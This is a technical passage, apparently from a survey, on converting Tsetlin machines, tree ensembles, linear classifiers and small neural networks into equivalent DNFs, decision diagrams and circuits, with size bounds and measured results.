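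Parity reaches this ceiling, and *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) provides a computer-checked proof. A Tsetlin machine for parity also needs exponentially many votes, because Goldmann's lower bound for boosted trees holds for any threshold on a weighted sum of terms. But a much smaller vote can still need many terms. If 21 clauses have one literal each, on 21 different features, their majority needs 352,716 terms, about a third of the ceiling of 1,048,576.

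### What shared features change

Clauses in trained machines usually share features. The IMDB machine has 175,000 literals over 5,000 features, so each feature appears in 35 clauses on average. The list of winning combinations remains a correct DNF, so the formulas above still give upper limits, but the shortest DNF can be much smaller.

One reason is that combinations can contradict each other. *Closed-Form Expressions for Global and Local Interpretation of Tsetlin Machines* gives a four-clause machine for "exactly one of A and B":

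- for: "A and not B", "not A and B"
- against: "A and B", "not A and not B"

If the clauses shared no features, two clauses for and two against, with two literals each, would need 13 terms. Here the clauses share A and B, so most of the 13 combinations require a feature to be both yes and no. The rest are repeats of two terms, "A and not B" and "not A and B", so the DNF has 4 literals while the machine has 8.

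One combination can also absorb another. Take a majority of the five clauses "A and B", "B and C", "C and D", "D and E" and "E and A". The first three clauses together give the term "A and B and C and D", which has four literals instead of six because B and C repeat. The first, second and fourth give "A and B and C and D and E", which is redundant because the shorter term already covers it. Five terms of four literals remain, and at least one of them is true exactly when at least four of the five features hold. If the clauses shared no features, the same vote would need ten terms of six literals.

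For large machines, the two upper limits are too high to be informative. If the IMDB machine's 1,000 clauses had exactly 175 literals each and shared no features, the formula covering clauses for and against would give roughly 10^1,150 terms. The other limit, for 5,000 features, is roughly 10^1,500 terms. The shortest DNF may be far smaller than either limit, but finding it would require working out how the clauses overlap.

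### Counting votes with a circuit

The DNF is long because it lists the combinations of clauses that win the vote. The decision depends only on the number of votes, which a circuit can count. Ji and Darwiche use a sorting network to count the votes in random forests, and the same network works for voting clauses.

A sorting network consists of comparators, each of which takes two values and outputs the larger one first. For yes/no values a and b, the larger is "a or b" and the smaller is "a and b", so a comparator is one OR and one AND. The network moves every yes to the front, so its t-th output is yes exactly when at least t of the inputs are yes.

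With four votes a, b, c and d, the first two comparators sort a with b and c with d. The next two compare the larger values of the two pairs with each other, and the smaller values with each other. The last comparator sorts the two middle results. The second output is

((a or b) and (c or d)) or (a and b) or (c and d)

which is true when at least two votes are yes. For the film-review machine, a and b are the clauses for, and c and d are the negated clauses against. Replacing the four letters with their clauses gives an exact expression with 28 literals, a third as many as in the DNF.

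Larger networks follow the same plan. They sort each half of the inputs, merge the values in odd positions of the two sorted halves, merge those in even positions, and finally compare neighbours. If m is a power of 2, this takes

m × log m × (log m − 1)/4 + m − 1

comparators, with logarithms to base 2. That is 5 comparators for 4 votes, 19 for 8, and 24,063 for 1,024. The number grows in proportion to m log² m.

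The IMDB machine has 1,000 clauses. Adding 24 inputs fixed at "no" brings the network to 1,024 inputs and 48,126 gates. The clauses contain about 174,000 ANDs, so counting the votes adds less than 30% to that. The decision is output 500 if the machine accepts ties and output 501 if it rejects them.

With more than two classes, the machine computes a total for each class and picks the highest. Ji and Darwiche handle this in forests by comparing two classes at a time. To check that class i has at least as high a total as class j, the network takes the votes that favour i over j and the negations of the votes that favour j over i. With m clauses per class, the network has 2m inputs, and output m gives the answer. The expression for class i joins these comparisons with AND. For ten classes with 500 clauses each, every class needs nine networks, which together contain 216,567 comparators.

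Most of the saving comes from nesting ANDs and ORs, and reusing intermediate results adds to it. *Bounds on the Size of Small Depth Circuits for Approximating Majority* (Amano, 2009) cites a construction by Leslie Valiant that computes the majority of m votes with a formula, which cannot reuse intermediate results. The formula's size is at most proportional to m^5.3. For 101 votes, m^5.3 is about 4 × 10^10, ignoring the constant factor. A formula of that size is far too long to read, but it is far smaller than the DNF, which has 2 × 10^29 terms.

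Converting some newer machines also requires counting inside the clauses. In the *Fuzzy-Pattern Tsetlin Machine* (2025), a clause starts with a fixed maximum number of votes and loses one for each literal that fails. If the maximum is 3, the clause still casts a vote when two literals fail. For a clause with ten literals, "at most two fail" takes C(10, 2) = 45 terms of eight literals each. A small sorting network inside each clause avoids listing these terms.

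### Counting votes for a solver

A SAT solver needs a CNF, and auxiliary variables keep the CNF short. The encoding of Przybysz and colleagues keeps a running count of the clauses that hold. For each pair of i and j, one auxiliary variable records whether at least j of the first i clauses hold. This is true if at least j of the first i − 1 clauses hold, or if at least j − 1 of them hold and clause i holds too. With 500 clauses on each side, the encoding needs 250,000 auxiliary variables per side.

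*Near-Optimal Encodings of Cardinality Constraints* (Krapivin, Przybocki and Subercaseaux, 2026) cites a shorter encoding by Carsten Sinz, which limits how many of m variables are true with 7m − 3 floor(log m) − 6 groups and 2m − 2 auxiliary variables. For 1,000 votes, it needs 6,967 groups and 1,998 variables, plus the groups that define the clauses. The paper's own encodings are smaller if the limit is a small fraction of m, but Sinz's is still the smallest known for a majority vote, where the limit is about half of m.

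Auxiliary variables also lower the maximum number of groups that any function needs. A second paper by the same three researchers, *The CNF Encoding Complexity of Boolean Functions* (2026), proves that every function of n features has a CNF with auxiliary variables whose number of groups is at most proportional to 2^(n/2). For 20 features, 2^(n/2) is 1,024, compared with the 524,288 groups that parity needs without auxiliary variables. However, the groups can be very wide, and a few auxiliary variables may not be enough to reach this bound. *CNF Encodings of Parity* (Emdin, Kulikov and colleagues, 2022) shows that parity with s auxiliary variables still needs a number of groups at least proportional to 2^(n/(s+1))/n.

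A solver can still be slow on a short encoding. Przybysz and colleagues trained three machines on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and used a solver to check whether flipping a few pixels could change a decision. They tested 200 images with a limit of 300 seconds each.

| Clauses | Solved, 1 pixel | Solved, up to 3 pixels | Solved, up to 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 162 | 124 |
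| 1,000 | 200 | 57 | 12 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 7 | 0 |

The largest machine has only four times as many clauses as the smallest, but the solver could no longer answer the hardest version of the question for even one image. The counting circuit keeps the converted vote small, but questions about the vote are still, in general, as hard to answer as they are for unrestricted circuits.

### Joining the clauses with OR

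Neither 48,000 gates nor thousands of auxiliary variables help a person read the model. Reading the clauses one by one is also impractical, since large datasets typically produce hundreds or thousands of them, according to *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection in Tsetlin Machines* (2025). Joining the strongest clauses for a class with OR generally gives a different function from the vote, even though the result looks like an ordinary DNF.

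Sharma, Granmo and Jiao (2022), in *On the Equivalence of the Weighted Tsetlin Machine and the Perceptron*, do this for Iris, a dataset with measurements of flowers from three species. For each species they take the ten clauses for it with the highest weights, join them with OR and simplify. The formula for class 1 is

x10 or x14 or x15 or x3

and the formula for class 3 begins

not x10 or not x11 or not x15 or ...

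If x10 is yes and x11 is no, both formulas are true, so they assign the flower to two species at once. The literals above involve five features, and both formulas are true for at least 26 of the 32 combinations of their values. Some of these combinations may be impossible, because the features come from numeric measurements. The formulas omit the clauses against each class, the weights and the comparison between classes, which would settle such a conflict. The paper calls them simplified expressions and reports no accuracy for them.

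The error can be large even when no clauses vote against. Five clauses of two literals each, with no variables in common, have 1,024 possible inputs. A majority vote accepts the 106 inputs on which at least three clauses hold, while an OR accepts the 781 on which at least one holds. The two agree on only 349 inputs, or 34%.

Przybysz and colleagues trace the confusion to the notation in earlier papers on Tsetlin machines, which used sums and ORs interchangeably. When two clauses both hold, their sum is 2, but their OR is only "true".

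*Closed-Form Expressions for Global and Local Interpretation of Tsetlin Machines* produces a readable summary by counting how often each literal appears in the clauses for a class. The summary is a ranking of features, so readers are unlikely to mistake it for an expression equivalent to the classifier.

The OR shortcut is exact if the machine accepts every input on which a clause for the class holds and accepts no other input. The machine for "exactly one of A and B" meets both conditions because each input satisfies exactly one of its four clauses. The film-review machine fails the second condition because it accepts a review with "excellent", "friendly" and "long" even though neither clause for the class holds. A solver can test both conditions by searching for an input that violates either one.

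## Converting random forests and boosted trees

A random forest also decides by a vote, but the votes come from decision trees instead of single terms. Each tree is easy to convert on its own into one term for each path to an accepting leaf, so the vote is again the hard part. One method unrolls the forest into a single large tree that needs no vote. Another keeps the trees and counts their votes with a circuit. For one dataset below, the two results differ in size by a factor of about 13,000.

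### Unrolling a forest into a single tree

Murtovi and colleagues illustrate unrolling with three trees that contain one test each. With "accept" and "reject" in place of their class labels, the trees are:

- Tree 1 votes to accept if x < 3 and to reject otherwise.
- Tree 2 votes to reject if y < 3 and to accept otherwise.
- Tree 3 votes to accept if x < 5 and to reject otherwise.

The procedure replaces each of the two leaves of tree 1 with a copy of tree 2, then replaces each of the four resulting leaves with a copy of tree 3. It keeps a running count of the votes along each path and labels the leaf at the end with the majority class.

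| x < 3 | y < 3 | x < 5 | Votes to accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 2 | accept |
| yes | yes | no | 1 | reject |
| yes | no | yes | 3 | accept |
| yes | no | no | 2 | accept |
| no | yes | yes | 1 | reject |
| no | yes | no | 0 | reject |
| no | no | yes | 2 | accept |
| no | no | no | 1 | reject |

The forest has 3 tests and 6 leaves, and the unrolled tree has 7 tests and 8 leaves. T trees with L leaves each give up to L^T leaves. One forest that Murtovi and colleagues converted, for the twonorm dataset, has 15 trees, each with depth 4, 31 nodes and 16 leaves. Unrolling it in full would give 16^15 = 2^60 leaves, about 10^18. The procedure is therefore only practical if it shrinks the tree while building it.

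### Shrinking the tree during construction

Two of the eight paths are impossible, because x cannot be below 3 without being below 5. To avoid such paths, the procedure records the interval of possible values for each input. When the interval already settles a test, the procedure skips the test and follows the only possible branch. In the example, tree 3 always votes to accept once x is below 3. Both remaining paths then end in "accept", so the test on y makes no difference there and disappears too. What remains is a tree with three tests: accept if x < 3, otherwise reject if y < 3, otherwise accept exactly if x < 5. As a formula, this is

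x < 3 or (x < 5 and not y < 3)

with 3 literals.

Merging identical subtrees also saves space. When trees 1 and 2 give different outputs, the forest's output is that of tree 3, so the full unrolled tree contains two copies of tree 3 that could be stored once. The procedure looks up each new subtree in a table of those it has already built and reuses the old one if it finds a match. The result is a decision diagram without a fixed order of tests.

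Merging and skipping implied tests can work against each other. Skipping a test in only one of two identical copies makes them different, so they can no longer merge. *Compilation-Based Explainability of Tree Ensembles* (Murtovi, 2025) gives a small ordered diagram that gains a node when the impossible paths are removed, even though its paths become shorter on average.

The procedure can also stop as soon as the remaining trees cannot change the outcome. If trees 1 and 2 both vote to reject, it doesn't need to attach tree 3. It can stop even earlier by checking which votes each remaining tree could cast on the current path. Below x < 3, tree 3 always votes to accept, so "accept" has two of the three votes before the procedure reaches tree 2. This check is slow because it searches every remaining tree. Murtovi and colleagues run it only while attaching the first half of the trees, and only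 if the leading class has at least 70% of the votes so far.

Early stopping makes the conversion faster but doesn't make the final diagram smaller. Every leaf below the stopping point would have had the same class, so merging would have reduced them to one leaf anyway. Murtovi and colleagues got the same diagram from every variant they ran to completion with a fixed order of trees.

Reordering the trees, in contrast, does change the size. A heuristic that always attaches the tree with the fewest reachable leaves next made the conversion slightly faster on average but nearly doubled the size of the result, from 1.62 to 3.03 times that of an ordered diagram. With reordering, different paths continue with different trees, so fewer of their subtrees match. For the ring dataset, the reordered version has 107 million nodes, compared with 190,706 for the ordered diagram.

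Murtovi later added a step that simplifies each tree before attaching it. The step removes tests that lead to the same vote on both sides once earlier tests on the path have narrowed the inputs. In one example, a tree with four tests collapses to a single leaf when y is known to be below 2. Without this step, a test that cannot affect the vote would still split the path, and the procedure would unroll all the remaining trees twice. The two copies might not merge afterwards because they would start from different intervals. With the trees in their original order, simplification made the diagrams a third smaller on average and reduced the diagram for ring from 5.1 million nodes to 340,078.

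Murtovi compares against a method that Gossen and Steffen published in 2021, which builds an ordered diagram for each tree and adds the diagrams together one by one. The leaves hold vote counts until the end, when the winning class replaces them, so the intermediate diagram can be much larger than the final one. In nine of 19 forests, it was at least 10 times larger, and in the worst case it was 141 times larger. Unrolling with simplification was about 20 times as fast as an improved version of this method and produced diagrams that were 3% smaller on average.

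### Measured sizes for random forests

The table compares three conversions. Murtovi and colleagues produced the ordered diagrams using the older method, as a baseline, and the unrolled diagrams using their own version with simplification. The circuits come from Ji and Darwiche, who count the votes with sorting networks. The circuit figures are totals across all the classes.

| Dataset | Trees | Forest nodes (diagrams) | Ordered diagram | Unrolled diagram | Forest nodes (circuit) | Circuit |
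|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| twonorm | 15 | 465 | 9,286,188 | 11,170,913 | 465 | 835 |
| segment | 15 | 329 | 9,216,490 | 8,341,151 | 337 | 8,734 |
| ecoli | 100 | 2,532 | 1,109,022 | 848,456 | 1,117 | 83,106 |
| ring | 25 | 625 | 190,706 | 340,078 | 615 | 641 |
| iris | 100 | 1,200 | 1,802 | 1,734 | 1,084 | 25,125 |
| mofn-3-7-10 | 100 | 2,904 | 15 | 24 | 2,904 | 4,100 |

The circuit is far smaller than the diagrams for twonorm and ring, whose forests have more than 200 distinct tests spread over 20 inputs. A diagram has to distinguish the very many possible combinations of intervals along its paths. For mofn-3-7-10, the diagrams are smaller because they remove repetition among the 100 trees, while the circuit keeps it.

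A forest can convert to a diagram as small as 15 nodes without having learned the right rule. In this dataset, as its name indicates, the correct label depends on whether at least 3 of 7 relevant features hold, out of 10 features in total. The forest was right on only 85% of the test cases, and an exact conversion reproduces its mistakes.

The number of classes matters more for the circuit than for the diagram. With k classes, a circuit contains k(k − 1) comparisons between one class and another. The iris circuit has 6 comparisons for three classes, and the ecoli circuit has 20 for five. Both forests have 100 trees, and both circuits have about 4,200 nodes per comparison. Most of the nodes are therefore used for counting votes, and doubling the number of classes would require roughly four times as many.

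Ji and Darwiche also built circuits for forests of 1,000 trees. The largest, for the seven-class segment dataset, took 324 seconds to build and has 3,837,629 nodes, or about 91,000 for each of the 42 comparisons. If the forest's trees are as large as those in the 15-tree forest, it has about 22,500 nodes, and the circuit is roughly 170 times as large. The diagram for a 15-tree forest on the same dataset has more than 8 million nodes.

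The two groups converted different forests, however. Ji and Darwiche trained new ones with the same number of trees and the same maximum depth, but used 85% of the data instead of 80%. Their ecoli forest has less than half as many nodes as the other group's. The segment data also seem to differ, because the test set sizes imply about 210 cases in one study and 2,300 in the other. Retraining could hardly explain why the ordered diagram for twonorm is 11,000 times the size of the circuit, but the corresponding factor of 13 for ecoli is less certain.

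Both studies also limited the trees to a depth of 4, or at most 16 leaves each, so their measurements do not show that unrolling works for forests with deep trees. A full tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves, and 15 such trees could unroll to 2^150 combinations of leaves. The circuit would be smaller for deep trees, since its size is at most proportional to the total size of the trees plus the gates needed for counting.

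A diagram for only one class can sometimes be much smaller. Murtovi relabels the leaves as "this class" or "another class" and merges identical subtrees again. For iris, the smallest of the three resulting diagrams has 523 nodes, compared with 1,802 for the whole forest. For shuttle, which has seven classes, the diagram for one class has only 206 nodes, compared with 477,618 for the whole forest.

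### The price of a circuit that answers questions

Most questions about unrestricted circuits are hard to answer, so Ji and Darwiche also build the restricted version they need for explanations. The table compares the average number of nodes per class.

| Dataset | Trees | Unrestricted circuit | Restricted version | Time for restricted version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wine-recog | 25 | 1,576 | 2,560,011 | 53 minutes |
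| ring | 25 | 322 | 206,401 | 9 minutes |
| twonorm | 10 | 299 | 195,235 | 74 seconds |
| iris | 100 | 8,851 | 119 | 4 seconds |
| mofn-3-7-10 | 100 | 2,062 | 22 | 0.5 seconds |

For ring, the restricted version is about as large as the ordered diagram, so the circuit's advantage is gone. For iris and mofn-3-7-10, the restricted version is much smaller than the circuit because it removes the repetition between trees. For twonorm, the forest has 10 trees here instead of 15. Ji and Darwiche handled 50 or more trees on 12 of their 19 datasets.

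### Adding scores instead of votes

In boosted trees, each leaf holds a real-valued score. With two classes, the model adds up the scores from all its trees and accepts the input if the total is above 0. Unrolling works as before, except that each path carries a running total instead of a vote count. Murtovi gives an example with three trees:

- Tree 1 gives 0.4 if x < 3 and y < 4, and 0.3 if x < 3 but y is at least 4. If x is at least 3, it gives −0.4 if y < 5 and −0.5 otherwise.
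- Tree 2 gives −0.1 if z < 3 and 0.1 otherwise.
- Tree 3 gives 0.1 if x < 2 and −0.2 otherwise.

Unrolling these trees produces 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 leaves with 14 different totals. A two-class forest of three trees can produce only four different vote counts. Subtrees can merge only if they lead to the same results, so few can merge when the leaves hold score totals, until the model's final step converts those totals to "accept" or "reject".

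Early stopping is possible if the procedure knows how much the remaining trees can add or subtract. After tree 1, trees 2 and 3 can add at most 0.2 and subtract at most 0.3. A score of −0.4 or −0.5 from tree 1 therefore already means rejection, and a score of 0.4 means acceptance. Only 0.3 leaves the decision open. In that case, the total fails to exceed 0 only if z < 3 and x is at least 2, so the model is equivalent to

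x < 3 and (y < 4 or not z < 3 or x < 2)

with 4 literals.

The scores on the decisive path add up to 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0, so a tiny positive rounding error would turn this rejection into an acceptance. Adding decimal numbers in a different order can change how a computer rounds the total. An exact conversion should therefore add the scores in the same order and with the same precision as the model, which limits how it can reorder the trees.

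With more than two classes, each class has its own set of trees, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. Murtovi first combines each set into one tree whose leaves hold the total for that class, then chains these trees together, keeping track of the highest total so far and its class. In an example with classes A, B and C and two one-test trees per class, this reduces the six tests to three. If x is at least 3, the model chooses B if y is at least 3 and A otherwise. If x is below 3, it chooses B if y is at least 2 and C otherwise.

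### Measured sizes for boosted trees

In Murtovi's measurements, boosted trees usually produced smaller diagrams than random forests for the same datasets, although they might be expected to grow more when converted because they can, in theory, be exponentially more compact than forests. The boosted models have up to 50 trees per class, with a depth of 3 or 4. The table gives the sizes of ordered diagrams, with the forest figures from Murtovi and colleagues.

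| Dataset | Forest nodes | Distinct tests | Diagram | Boosted-tree nodes | Distinct tests | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wine-recog | 399 | 152 | 9,124,186 | 552 | 76 | 29,742 |
| appendicitis | 722 | 207 | 1,118,961 | 328 | 48 | 8,287 |
| ecoli | 2,532 | 379 | 1,109,022 | 2,370 | 184 | 102,640 |
| shuttle | 1,296 | 205 | 477,618 | 2,026 | 143 | 60,251 |
| glass2 | 445 | 159 | 420,024 | 540 | 107 | 312,644 |
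| ann-thyroid | 555 | 146 | 210,832 | 1,302 | 113 | 162,056 |

The boosted models have fewer distinct tests in every row, which is probably one reason their diagrams are smaller. On appendicitis, which has seven inputs, the forest's 207 tests allow up to 25 billion cells, the combinations of intervals within which the answer cannot change. The boosted model's 48 tests allow at most 1.8 million, and its test accuracy is about the same, at 91% compared with the forest's 90%. The models also differ in the number and depth of their trees, so this is not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that it is useful to count a model's distinct tests before trying to convert it.

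One boosted model, trained on zoo, a dataset of animals in seven classes, shrank from 772 nodes to a diagram of 290. The model has only 16 distinct tests, which allow at most 65,536 combinations of results.

Unrolling made the boosted-tree diagrams about 8% smaller than the ordered ones on average, and much faster to build. For ann-thyroid, the build time fell from 45 minutes to about one second. Unrolling never creates impossible paths, whereas the ordered method removes them only after combining two diagrams, when the result may already be enormous. For ecoli, an intermediate diagram reached 111 million nodes, and removing the impossible paths reduced it to 409,184.

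A circuit can add up arbitrary scores using binary addition, which a sorting network that counts equal votes cannot do. Murtovi does not measure such circuits, but their size can be estimated for the glass2 model, which has 50 trees with 540 nodes, 295 of them leaves. If each score is a 32-bit whole number of some small unit, selecting the right leaf and its score in every tree takes at most about 10,000 gates. Adding the 50 scores takes 49 additions of up to 38 bits, or about 17,000 more gates at nine gates per bit. Converting the result to an NNF circuit at most doubles its size, to around 54,000 gates. This is 100 times the size of the model but about a sixth of the size of the ordered diagram.

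### Searching for the smallest equivalent tree

Unrolling produces an equivalent diagram, but not necessarily the smallest one. In the first example, the result happens to be the smallest possible tree because its answer depends on all three tests, so no tree with fewer tests could be equivalent. For larger forests, Vidal and colleagues' born-again tree method searches directly for the smallest single tree.

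The search works on boxes, which are blocks of neighbouring cells. If the forest gives the same answer everywhere in a box, one leaf is enough. Otherwise, the method considers every way to cut the box in two with a single test, finds the smallest tree for each part, and keeps the cut with the smallest total size. Different sequences of cuts can produce the same box, so the method uses dynamic programming, storing each box's result for reuse.

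The number of boxes grows even faster than the number of cells, so memory soon runs out. When Murtovi ran the method on the same 19 forests, using a machine with 502 GB of memory, it finished on only six. If each forest's tests divide evenly among its inputs, those six have at most about 600 million cells each, while the upper bound for each of the other 13 is above 20 billion.

On the six forests where the search for the smallest equivalent tree finished, Murtovi's unrolling was 30 to 832 times as fast, and its diagrams were smaller than the trees. A diagram can be smaller than the smallest tree because it stores a repeated subtree only once. Finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, so a faster exact method for all forests is unlikely. Vidal and colleagues offer a faster heuristic, which produces an equivalent tree that may not be the smallest.

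## Converting linear models and neural networks

A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features that are true of the input, and accepts the input if the total reaches a threshold. Logistic regression, naive Bayes and single neurons with a yes/no output all decide this way. Such a classifier converts into a small decision diagram if its weights are small whole numbers. A neural network chains many of these sums together, and its diagram can become large when several neurons use the same features.

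### One neuron as a decision diagram

An ordered decision diagram can test the features one at a time and keep a running sum. If two paths have tested the same features and reached the same sum, they will give the same result for any values of the remaining features, so they can share a node.

Suppose a neuron with five features accepts when

2A + 2B + C + D − E ≥ 3

The table follows the running sum through the features in alphabetical order.

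| Features tested | Possible sums | Certain to be rejected | Certain to be accepted | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | | | 0 |
| A | 0, 2 | | | 0, 2 |
| A, B | 0, 2, 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| A, B, C | 0 to 5 | 0, 1 | 4, 5 | 2, 3 |
| A, B, C, D | 0 to 6 | 0, 1, 2 | 4, 5, 6 | 3 |

If the sum is 0 after A and B, then C and D can add only 2, so the neuron must reject. If it is 4, E can subtract only 1, so the neuron must accept. Only the open sums need a node, which makes 7 nodes. A full tree over five features has 31 tests. Written as a formula, the neuron is

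(A and B) or ((A or B) and ((C and D) or (not E and (C or D))))

with 9 literals.

Shi and colleagues give the general bound for this construction. If the weights and the threshold are whole numbers whose absolute values add up to W, the diagram has on the order of n × W nodes and takes time of the same order to build. In the example, n is 5 and W is 10. The diagram can be much smaller than a flat list of rules. A majority vote over 21 features needs 352,716 terms as a DNF, but its diagram needs only one node for each possible pair of yes and no counts so far. Both counts stay between 0 and 10 while the vote is undecided, so 11 × 11 = 121 nodes are enough.

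With arbitrary real weights, every combination of features may produce a different sum, so the n × W bound no longer applies. Hei Chan and Adnan Darwiche proved a bound in 2003 that holds for any weights, which Shih (2019) explains in *Explaining Classifiers*. After k features there are at most 2^k running sums, which keeps the top of the diagram small. Near the bottom, the remaining n − k features can add at most 2^(n−k) different amounts. The running sum matters only because it determines which of these amounts would reach the threshold, so there are at most 2^(n−k) − 1 cases where the classification is still undecided. The two limits cross halfway down, and the total is on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes.

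For 20 features, adding up the smaller limit at each level gives at most 3,059 nodes, however many decimal places the weights have. For 256 features, 2^(n/2) is about 3 × 10^38. An algorithm that always does much better is unlikely, because compiling a linear classifier into such a diagram is NP-hard. *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width* (Chubarian, Joyce and Turán, 2025) cites a proof that some linear classifiers need exponentially large ordered diagrams.

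### Rounding the weights

Trained weights are rarely whole numbers, but multiplying them by 100 and dropping the remaining decimals turns them into whole numbers. If none of the resulting 256 weights exceeds 99 in absolute value, the running sum has at most 25,345 possible values, and the diagram has at most about 6.5 million nodes. Keeping each further decimal place multiplies this limit by about ten.

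The diagram then computes the same function as the rounded neuron, which may differ from the original. Cutting the weights and threshold of the three-input neuron from the first section to one decimal place doesn't change its function, but cutting them to whole numbers changes its output on two of the eight input combinations.

Shi and colleagues measured the trade-off on USPS, a dataset of 16-by-16-pixel handwritten digits. They trained single neurons with 256 inputs to tell 0 from 1, using ten random starting points, and rounded the weights before converting them. Average test accuracy was 98.6% with two digits of precision and about 97.8% with one. Diagram size grew exponentially with the number of digits of precision, and at five digits all ten conversions ran out of memory. The results were similar across all 45 pairs of handwritten digits. The accuracy figures don't show how often the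 rounded neuron disagreed with the original, because two classifiers with equal accuracy can make different mistakes.

Chubarian and colleagues describe a method that does limit the disagreement. It merges nodes whose running sums are close, choosing them by estimating how likely the remaining features are to lead to acceptance. For a naive Bayes classifier, the diagram's size is polynomial in the number of features, the number of bits in the classifier's probabilities and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted relative error. The error guarantee applies to inputs drawn from the classifier's own probability model, so it may not hold for data that the model describes badly.

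The method also covers some models in which features interact. A score may contain a product such as AB, which counts only if both features hold. The diagram then has to remember A as well as the running sum until it has tested B. Chubarian and colleagues give an example that accepts when

A + B + C + D − AB − CD ≥ 2

If the diagram tests the features in the order A, B, C, D, it never has to record the value of more than one earlier feature. The part A + B − AB is 1 if A or B holds and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression simplifies to "(A or B) and (C or D)". In a model where each feature interacts with many others, the diagram may have to record the values of many features at once, and its size can grow exponentially with the number of values recorded.

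### Connecting the neurons

If every neuron in a network outputs yes or no, the size of the network's circuit is the sum of the sizes of its neurons' circuits. In a binarised network, whose weights are all +1 or −1, these circuits are especially simple because each neuron fires when at least a certain number of literals are true. A sorting network can compute this, as in the conversion of a Tsetlin machine.

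One network that Shih trained has 64 inputs, 5 hidden neurons that each read all of them, and 2 output neurons. Sorting 64 values takes 543 comparators, or 1,086 gates, so the five hidden neurons need 5,430 gates. The final decision depends on only five yes/no values. A decision tree over them needs at most 31 tests, or 93 gates. The whole network therefore becomes a circuit of about 5,500 gates.

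This circuit is unrestricted, so most questions about it are hard to answer. Each neuron has an ordered diagram, but an AND of two hidden neurons joins parts that share all 64 features, which breaks decomposability. An ordered diagram for the whole network has to track all five counts at once. Each count has up to 65 possible values, so a single level of the diagram could have up to 65^5 combinations, or about 1.2 billion. Each extra hidden neuron adds 1,086 gates to the circuit but multiplies this limit by 65.

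### The digit networks of 2019 and 2020

In 2020, Shi and colleagues converted small convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at many places in an image. Each network distinguished one USPS digit from another. The first layer moved a 3-by-3 filter over the image in steps of two pixels to produce a 7-by-7 grid. The second moved a 2-by-2 filter over that grid to produce a 3-by-3 grid, and a single neuron took the nine results as input. The neurons had smooth outputs during training, which Shi and colleagues replaced with yes/no outputs before converting the networks to logic.

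No neuron in the network has more than nine inputs. The bound for arbitrary weights gives at most 57 diagram nodes for a neuron with nine inputs and at most 7 for one with four. The 59 neurons therefore need at most 2,913 nodes in total, or about 8,700 ANDs and ORs.

Shi and colleagues compiled each network into a sentential decision diagram to answer questions about it. A sentential decision diagram is a deterministic decomposable circuit that can branch on statements about groups of features, whereas an ordinary decision diagram branches on one feature at a time. The compiler works from the inputs upwards, combining two diagrams at each gate. Combining two diagrams takes time proportional to the product of their sizes, so a long series of combinations can take exponential time.

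| Task | Test accuracy | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 98.74% | 5,900 | 28,735 |
| 1 or 2, first network | 98.18% | 1,298 | 3,653 |
| 1 or 2, second network | 96.93% | 203 | 440 |

The restricted form did not grow explosively here, probably partly because of how the filters are laid out. Each of the nine values that reach the last neuron depends on a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and neighbouring patches share only one row or column. The parts are therefore almost decomposable before compilation begins. The patches together cover only 13 by 13 pixels, so 87 of the 256 pixels cannot affect the answer. These results are weak evidence about networks in which every neuron takes the whole image as input.

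The diagrams allow exact averages to be computed over all 2^256 images. The two networks for telling 1 from 2 differ in accuracy by little more than one percentage point, but reversing a decision takes 11.77 pixel changes on average in the first and 3.62 in the second. Nearly all of these images look like noise. On the test images, the gap is smaller, at 4.47 changes compared with 2.61.

Shih's thesis gives compile times for similar networks and a different method, while Shi and colleagues give none. The method starts with a guess at the diagram. A SAT solver then looks for an input for which the diagram and the network give different outputs. If it finds one, the method uses that input to add a node and searches again. If it finds none, the diagram is exact. To keep this manageable, Shih considered only images within a fixed number of pixel changes of a given image. The table shows the largest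 such region that the method finished within one hour.

| Network | Starting image | Pixel changes | Images in the region | Diagram nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 64 inputs | digit 0 | up to 7 | 704 million | 2,202 | 36 minutes |
| Fully connected, 64 inputs | digit 8 | up to 7 | 704 million | 2,431 | 53 minutes |
| Fully connected, 64 inputs | smiling face | up to 4 | 679,121 | 6,048 | 56 minutes |
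| Convolutional, 256 inputs | digit 0 | up to 6 | 378 billion | 1,469 | 8 minutes |
| Convolutional, 256 inputs | digit 8 | up to 6 | 378 billion | 3,345 | 58 minutes |
| Convolutional, 256 inputs | smiling face | up to 5 | 9 billion | 3,269 | 28 minutes |

The fully connected network, which produced the 5,500-gate circuit, was harder to compile than the convolutional network. Shih shrank its images to 8 by 8 pixels for that reason, but it was still harder to compile with a quarter as many inputs. A convolutional network trained on the same small images compiled in full, with no limit on the number of changes. The smiling face was also harder to compile than the digits. Both networks had seen only 0s and 8s in training, and their behaviour around an unfamiliar image seems to be less regular.

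Even a diagram that covers only a small region of the input space can be used to count the inputs there that receive a given label. Of the 378 billion images that differ from an image of the digit 0 by at most six pixels, the convolutional network classifies about 20 million, or 0.005%, as an 8.

More recent work can count inputs without building a diagram. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) keeps each neuron as a constraint of the form "at least this many of these literals hold" and passes the constraints to solvers and to model counters, which count the inputs that satisfy them. It argues that a trained network can be expected to have some inputs for which a small change reverses its answer, so proving only that one exists may reveal little. The method avoids a huge intermediate diagram, but each new question requires a new run of the solver or counter.

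### Networks with real-valued numbers

In most modern networks, neurons pass each other numbers rather than yes/no values. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its output is a number even if all its inputs are yes/no features, so it has no truth table of its own. A circuit can still compute the network by doing the arithmetic in binary, as with the scores of boosted trees.

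If the inputs are real numbers too, the basic statements in the logic become linear inequalities. Suppose a network has one ReLU that receives x − y and another that receives y − x, and it accepts if their outputs add up to at least 1. When x is larger than y, the first outputs x − y and the second outputs 0. When y is larger, the roles are reversed. The network is therefore equivalent to

(x − y ≥ 1) or (y − x ≥ 1)

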